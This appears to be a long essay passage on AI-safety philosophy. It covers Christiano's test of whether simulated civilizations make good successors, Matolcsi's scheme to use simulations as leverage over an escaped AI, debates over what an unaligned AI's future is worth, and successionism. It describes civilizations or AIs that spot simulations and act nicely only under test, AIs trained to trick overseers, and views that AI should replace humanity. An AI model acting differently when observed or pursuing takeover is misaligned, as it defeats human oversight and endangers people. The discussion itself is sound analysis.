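The test can work without detecting selfishness, because a selfish civilization that can't tell whether it is in a simulation, and cedes control in the hope of escaping, will also cede control outside one. The danger is a civilization that finds a flaw in its fake history and learns to recognise a simulation. It could cede control during tests and keep it otherwise, and the developers would mistake it for a nice one. If only 10% of civilizations were nice, the scheme would fail once more than about one in eighty of the mean ones could do this.

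Even an accurate test could do great harm to the simulated populations, and the comparison with a 10% risk of extinction leaves this harm out. *Philosophical Cyborg* argues that creatures with human-level intelligence would probably feel something like pain, and that nested simulations would multiply their suffering. If 10% of civilizations are nice, developers reject an average of nine for each one they release, and each rejected civilization has its own history of wars and diseases. Shutting one down would kill everyone in it. Keeping it running would use up resources and leave its people under the developers' control. Christiano's alternative test, which needs less computation, would involve fewer people, but probing them under many conditions could put the same people through one crisis after another.

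It also leaves out the wish to remain in one's own world, a wish Christiano treats sceptically. Suppose a civilization's members would lose a fraction h of what they value by exchanging their own world for a place in someone else's. Even with a perfect test, the shuffle would be worth only 1 − h to them, so they would prefer to gamble on alignment if h were more than 10%.

### From evolved aliens to trained AI

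If the test worked, it would show that some evolved aliens were good successors, but nobody expects to build AI by rerunning evolution. Christiano therefore considers how much the aliens' origins could change before the argument failed. He doubts that using smaller planets or guiding evolution would matter much, and he also mentions evolving a smaller population over more generations. He thinks the argument from the golden rule is more robust to such changes than the argument from decision theory. The decision theory argument should still apply as long as the aliens' historical record is convincing enough to fool them, but he is very unsure of the right answer.

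All these variations still involve separate creatures that evolved and live in a society. A system that developers train to do useful work may have neither an evolutionary history nor a society, which puts it much further from the symmetrical case that Christiano finds compelling. It would also be harder to test than simulated aliens, which evolved to survive in their own world. Developers train AI to behave in ways that people approve of, so if it says that it would have ceded control, it may only be giving the kind of answer that its training rewarded.

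A commenter on the essay doubted that the argument could extend far beyond simulated evolution. Human values are complex and fragile, the commenter argued, so a good successor would have to come from a process that roughly copied them, such as rerunning evolution or an attempt at alignment that almost worked. This is a reasonable objection to successors that are supposed to do things we value. It is weaker against indirectly good successors, whose own tastes could be worthless to us. But the case for indirectly good successors depends even more on the AI being like us, because it assumes that the AI's choice and ours follow the same reasoning.

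### Simulations as leverage over AI

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes using simulations to influence an AI that has already escaped human control. If humans succeed in aligning AI and spread through the universe, they could simulate many societies that are about to build AI. They would watch any unaligned AI that took over one of these societies, and reward it with ten real planets if it let humans live freely on Earth and altered its own code so that it would never harm them. It would have to do this before it became intelligent enough to discover whether it was in a simulation. An AI that refused could expect at best a server to run on. An unaligned AI that took over the real world would not know whether it was in a simulation, so it would have a reason to spare us.

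Suppose the AI values every planet equally and assigns probability p to being in such a simulation. If it spares us, it gains ten planets with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, so it should spare us if p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. Christiano's selfish civilization needed a p of about 47%, because it had to give up its whole world. Matolcsi admits that the AI could lose much more than one planet if sparing humans delayed its expansion, since some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. To make up for this, Matolcsi proposes that humans offer the AI more.

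Wei Dai, whose proposal became UDT, objected in the comments that nothing we do today would bind our descendants, so the AI can't know that they will run the simulations or pay the reward. Matolcsi agreed that the commitment wouldn't be binding, but compared it to a child's solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, which the child would usually keep after growing up rich. Wei Dai replied that the fraction would matter more to future utilitarians, who could keep turning extra resources into more of what they value, whereas a rich adult gains little from a bit more money. Another commenter, Buck, advised against committing to the scheme because such bargains could be very dangerous, and suggested committing only to think carefully about it later.

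Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI could run simulations too. After taking over, it could create many young AIs in worlds where they gained nothing by sparing humans, so that a young AI would doubt that its simulators were friendly. If humans had one chance in a thousand of keeping control, the AI could match our expected number of simulations by running about a thousandth as many as we would if we kept control. Matolcsi answered that the AI would also have to offer more than we would. Some humans would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, whereas an AI that valued all planets equally would have no reason to give up more than one for it.

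Christiano says his argument is fundamentally different from using decision theory to constrain an AI, because he uses decision theory to guide our behaviour. Matolcsi's proposal works only if an AI believes that our descendants will keep a promise after they are safe. Christiano's nice civilization makes no such promise. It already has the power to release the simulated civilization when it decides whether to do so, although it still has to guess how many other civilizations would do the same.

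## How much would an unaligned AI's future be worth?

Developers will build AI by training it, so a good successor among simulated aliens is little evidence of what an ordinary unaligned AI would do with the universe. In his 2018 interview, Christiano described how an optimist might answer that question. Someone could build an agent that wants only paperclips, but they would have to go out of their way, and perhaps it would take a botched attempt at alignment. Evolution was a blind search and it produced us, so the optimist expects a similar search over AI systems to produce something worthwhile too. The optimist also thinks we should pass our own good luck on.

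Christiano compares AI with an automated PepsiCo to unsettle this confidence. We also create companies to do useful work, but few people would give one control of the galaxies. He allows that maximizing profit, or some distorted goal that grew out of it, might be valuable in itself, and that useful AI might be nothing like a company. He claims only that neither is obvious, so the comparison leaves open how good a typical AI's future would be.

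In the interview, Christiano extended his worry about misplaced sympathy to property. When he told people that automated companies might come to control resources that no human could direct, they usually answered that we would simply take the resources back, since a machine has no right to own anything. He doubted that society would do this, because the systems would plead for their rights as eloquently as any human, even if they wanted "random garbage".

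His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, replied that he wants pigs to have good lives but wouldn't give them a share of the economy to run as they like. Christiano agreed, but thought most people connect moral concern more closely with a right to self-determination. People treat pigs terribly, but he thought AI systems were more likely to escape this treatment because they would lobby so effectively for themselves. He was modestly confident in these views, calling them "40% views" rather than 80% ones.

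### Christiano's estimate

Christiano guesses that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover 25% of the expected value we lose by building it. He adds that the figure could fall to 0% or rise above 90% with more thought. If a future with nothing of value is worth 0 and a future under aligned AI is worth 1, his guess puts the average unaligned AI at 0.25, far below the 0.9 that a good successor needs.

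Some unaligned AIs could be good successors even if the average is this low. Suppose that one in five would create a future worth 0.95 and the other four would create futures worth 0.075. The average is 0.25, yet a fifth of them clear the bar. If no AI's future is worse than nothing, as many as 28% could clear it. Someone who could identify them would have a much better fallback than someone who picked at random.

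The 25% could also reflect doubt about ethics. Christiano might think there is a 25% chance that nearly any intelligent civilization is as good as ours, and a 75% chance that nearly all unaligned AIs are worthless. The average would still be 25%, but either nearly all unaligned AIs would be good successors or almost none would, and we would find out which by doing moral philosophy rather than by comparing AIs. His wide range suggests that at least some of his doubt is about ethics.

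In the interview, Christiano said that a future half as good as one run by humans would be half as bad as extinction, so avoiding it would be half as important. He didn't think a factor of two would decide what anyone should work on. The comparison with extinction assumes that the universe would be worthless without us. If aliens would use our galaxies half as well as we could, the half-as-good AI future would be no better than extinction.

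### Barnett's case that alignment may not matter

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett questions whether a utilitarian should expect unaligned AI to do worse than aligned AI. He considers total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. A total utilitarian has no reason to favour human preferences over an AI's, so alignment would matter only if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious or to want to create other conscious beings.

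Barnett sees no good reason to expect aligned and unaligned AIs to differ in consciousness. An AI with an arbitrary goal could still enjoy achieving it, just as people enjoy owning luxury watches. Consciousness appears to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it is probably not a rare accident. Many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and machines could process information that way too. Aligned and unaligned AIs will probably also go through similar early training on human data.

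Barnett finds the argument about creating conscious beings more plausible but still weak, because few humans are total utilitarians. When people bring conscious creatures into existence, they mostly do it to use them, as in farming. Most people also want to keep wild places natural, even where a utilitarian would rather build data centres full of happy minds. Barnett expects humans with aligned AI to spend their wealth mainly on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would then depend on whether conscious or non-conscious AIs were cheaper to use, as it would in an economy run by unaligned AI.

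Barnett concludes that the value of alignment work is unclear to a total utilitarian and may be close to zero. If the two futures were worth about the same on average, an ordinary unaligned AI would meet Christiano's standard without any test. But Barnett mostly argues that we don't know which future would be better, and that uncertainty is a weak basis for an irreversible choice.

Barnett also considers moral views other than utilitarianism. He thinks alignment is clearly valuable to people who want the human species to survive for its own sake, and to people who care mainly about those alive now. These two groups disagree about delaying AI. Someone devoted to the species might postpone a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Someone who cares mainly about the present generation would want the cure sooner.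 Barnett guesses that delay would harm the present generation if the risk of extinction from AI were below one in three.

### Value made on purpose

A commenter who works on AI safety objected that Barnett had focused on the wrong source of value. They expected almost all value to come from someone deliberately creating good lives, and very little from the enjoyment of AIs that happened to be conscious while they worked. Suppose, for illustration, that deliberately created lives contain 100 times as much wellbeing per unit of computing power as ordinary economic activity. Devoting 1% of computing power to such lives would then produce about half of all wellbeing, and devoting 10% would produce more than 90%.

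On this view, it hardly matters that most humans are not utilitarians. The commenter suggested that people who mainly want status might compete for land on Earth or the most impressive stars, which would let everyone else buy computing power cheaply. They expected people to become more altruistic after long reflection, and to agree with one another more than with an AI. Even an AI that tried to create good experiences might have a different idea of what was good, and by the commenter's standards it could easily achieve a hundredth as much with the same resources.

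Barnett replied that happiness counts just as much when someone pursues it selfishly. The commenter answered that there are only about ten billion humans, and selfish beings won't fill the universe with happy lives unless someone wants more of them to exist. Barnett countered that ten billion very rich humans might enjoy less total wellbeing than a much larger population of poorer AIs. The commenter thought both amounts would be tiny compared with what a deliberate effort to create wellbeing could achieve. Barnett still saw no strong reason to expect more of that effort from humans than from AIs.

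Another commenter offered a toy model that supplies one. It assumes there are a million sets of values compatible with human moral concepts. Humans hold some of them, including the commenter's own, and an unaligned AI civilization holds a random selection. If each civilization holds 1,000 sets and divides its resources equally among them, humans will devote a thousandth of their resources to the commenter's values. The AIs have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding those values, so on average they will devote a millionth of their resources to them.

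Human control is 1,000 times better in the model only because the model assigns no value to what the other 999,999 sets of values would produce. If many of them would also produce happy lives, as Barnett expects, the advantage shrinks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how closely an agent must share your values to produce much that you would value.

A further reply was that even a utilitarian who thinks both futures are equally good should support alignment for its option value, because humans could still hand control to AI later. Barnett answered that humans who delay will also be replaced by their children, so keeping the option open favours the values of one species. Another commenter pointed out that the option is valuable to you only if you expect whoever holds it to share your outlook and choose reasonably.

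### Are trained AIs closer to us than aliens?

In a separate exchange with Barnett, a commenter estimated that handing the universe to aliens would preserve 50% to 90% of the value of human control, while an AI takeover would preserve only 10% to 30%. The commenter would also have been happy with dogs as successors, if someone made them as intelligent as humans in a reasonable way. The commenter was willing to trade places with aliens, as in Christiano's shuffle, because their position is somewhat like ours, but felt this intuition less strongly for AI.

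The low figure applies to AIs that have seized power. The commenter took such a seizure as strong evidence that the AI's makers had failed to give it good values. To show how strange such an AI might be, the commenter imagined training it for the equivalent of 100 million years to predict low-quality web text and generated data. Developers would then select it harshly for results, and in doing so reward it for tricking its overseers. The commenter described this as somewhat worse than the typical case. A large training set at that time had 100 trillion words or word fragments, which at one second each would come to only about three million years.

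Barnett found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs, because AIs learn from human data and humans will try hard to align them, while nothing comparable would push aliens towards our values. He compared it to preferring aliens to our own genetically engineered descendants. He added that evolution and culture reward deception too, so aliens might be just as ruthless. These are good reasons to expect an AI to understand human values, but as Barnett acknowledged, an AI can learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences.

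When the commenter asked for numbers, Barnett's were surprisingly similar. Taking aligned AI built tomorrow as 100%, he valued unaligned AI at 15% if built tomorrow and 25% if built in 100 years. But he gave aligned AI built in 100 years only 50%, because he cares about people alive today and their communities, much of which would be gone by then. His figures therefore measure something different from Christiano's 25%, which is mainly about the distant universe. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers.

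Barnett and the commenter each thought Christiano's essay supported their own view. The commenter cited the PepsiCo passage as a good argument that AI built in the default way might have little moral value. Barnett thought the essay mainly argued that unaligned AI might be valuable. Each was right about part of it, since Christiano defends some unaligned AIs but not whichever one we happen to build. The commenter eventually suggested that they had been talking past each other and might have only minor disagreements about the numbers.

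### Futures worse than nothing

Christiano's range for the value that an unaligned AI might recover goes no lower than 0%, but a future full of suffering would be worth less than nothing. One commenter on his essay, whose ethics focus on suffering, would accept an unaligned AI as long as it didn't create much more suffering in the universe. To explain why it might, they quoted a paper they had co-written. Animals evolved to feel pain because it guides behaviour, and there may be no simpler way to guide it. An AI that built huge numbers of robots or software workers might make them able to feel pain for the same reason. Humans evolved to feel empathy, but an AI with no rivals or partners might have no reason to develop it or to spare its workers pain.

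How bad this would be depends on what it takes to suffer. An indifferent AI could create suffering on an enormous scale without noticing if simple programs can suffer, but suffering might be much less common if it requires a particular kind of self-awareness. A commenter on Barnett's essay doubted that intelligent minds would need pain, since people working hard towards a goal mostly avoid it, but thought that fear and stress might still be useful to such minds. The commenter also expected AIs to spend far more time producing things than enjoying them, so their working conditions could matter more than Barnett's focus on consumption suggests.

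Even a small chance of such a future would greatly reduce the average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unaligned AI's future would be as bad as an aligned one would be good, and that otherwise it would be worth Christiano's 0.25. The average would then be 0.125. At a 20% chance, it would be 0, the same as an empty universe.

Human control doesn't remove this danger. The same paper warned that an AI designed to care only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like theirs, might be indifferent to the suffering of everything else. Bradley and Saad see another danger in alignment itself. They imagine Emma, an emulated brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company confines her, watches her and alters her goals, all standard AI safety methods. If Emma is a moral patient, these methods could involve deceiving her, making her suffer or wrongfully destroying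 her, and the company could repeat these wrongs on a huge scale by copying systems like her.

If an aligned future contained billions of mistreated workers, it would be worth less than we have assumed and easier for an unaligned AI to match. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay building systems that merit moral consideration until they know how to treat them ethically. They don't take the lower value of such a future as a reason to build unaligned AI.

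### Successionism

Some people want AI to inherit the world whether or not it shares human values. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google co-founder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through rewards, who said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity (openparliament.ca).

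The journalist Sigal Samuel calls such people AI successionists. By her definition, they see AI as humanity's rightful heir and possible moral superior, and think it is wrong even to align AI with human values. They would hand the world over to AI even if humans went extinct as a result.

Christiano agrees with them that the best heirs to the universe might not be human, but he would still align AI first. He would hand over control early only as a fallback, and only to an AI he had reason to think was good. Sutton, who advises against resisting succession, doesn't distinguish between successors in this way.

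According to AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Christiano would count alignment as a success if it left the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as we were when we built them. He doesn't insist that humans control every future mind. His standard allows for a long line of successors, provided that we don't leave the next one with a worse problem than our own.

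An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a more limited handover. Present human values would govern the space around us, while AIs that pursue the good would use more distant regions to create as much value as possible. The essay argues that these AIs need only improve on what would happen otherwise, which is likely to fall well short of the best possible future. If humans with aligned AI would achieve only 40% of the possible value, AIs that achieved 50% would be an improvement. Unlike Sutton's proposal, this one specifies what the AIs should try to do, and someone would still have to make sure that they had that goal.

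The utilitarian case for replacement doesn't depend on evolution. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. If a universe of blissful AIs would be worth twice as much as a human future, a utilitarian who cared only about the total would accept nearly a 50% chance of ending up with nothing.

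Forum users discussing his article in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* replied that utilitarians can have good reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might be incapable of wellbeing or might have lives that are worse than nothing. One user added that even someone who wanted a universe of flourishing AIs would have to solve alignment, because a misaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal instead. Another answered that an AI could be very good at maximizing its own wellbeing and still wipe out humanity. That is possible, but developers would first have to give the AI the goal of maximizing its wellbeing and ensure that it kept that goal, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to learn to do.

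Users also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes, and one pointed out that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. His alternative, eigenism, gives more moral weight to those who are more closely connected to us. Critics worried that this could justify favouring one's own sex or nation. One said that a table in the paper on eigenism implies that a family dog has about 75% as much moral weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. Hendrycks denies that his view supports racism. People can oppose human extinction without accepting eigenism, for instance because extinction would kill everyone now alive.

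The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word "successionism" is too narrow, because many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want posthumans to replace our species. They want these posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, with enhanced bodies or with minds uploaded to computers. Torres gives the example of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has argued that humans must merge with machines to survive.

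Some of these people say that ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres thinks this is implausible, because posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources we consume. Torres is predicting the result of their plans, which they may not want. Torres concedes, for example, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. The prediction also raises a difficulty for Christiano, whose estimates of value mostly leave out what happens to people on Earth.
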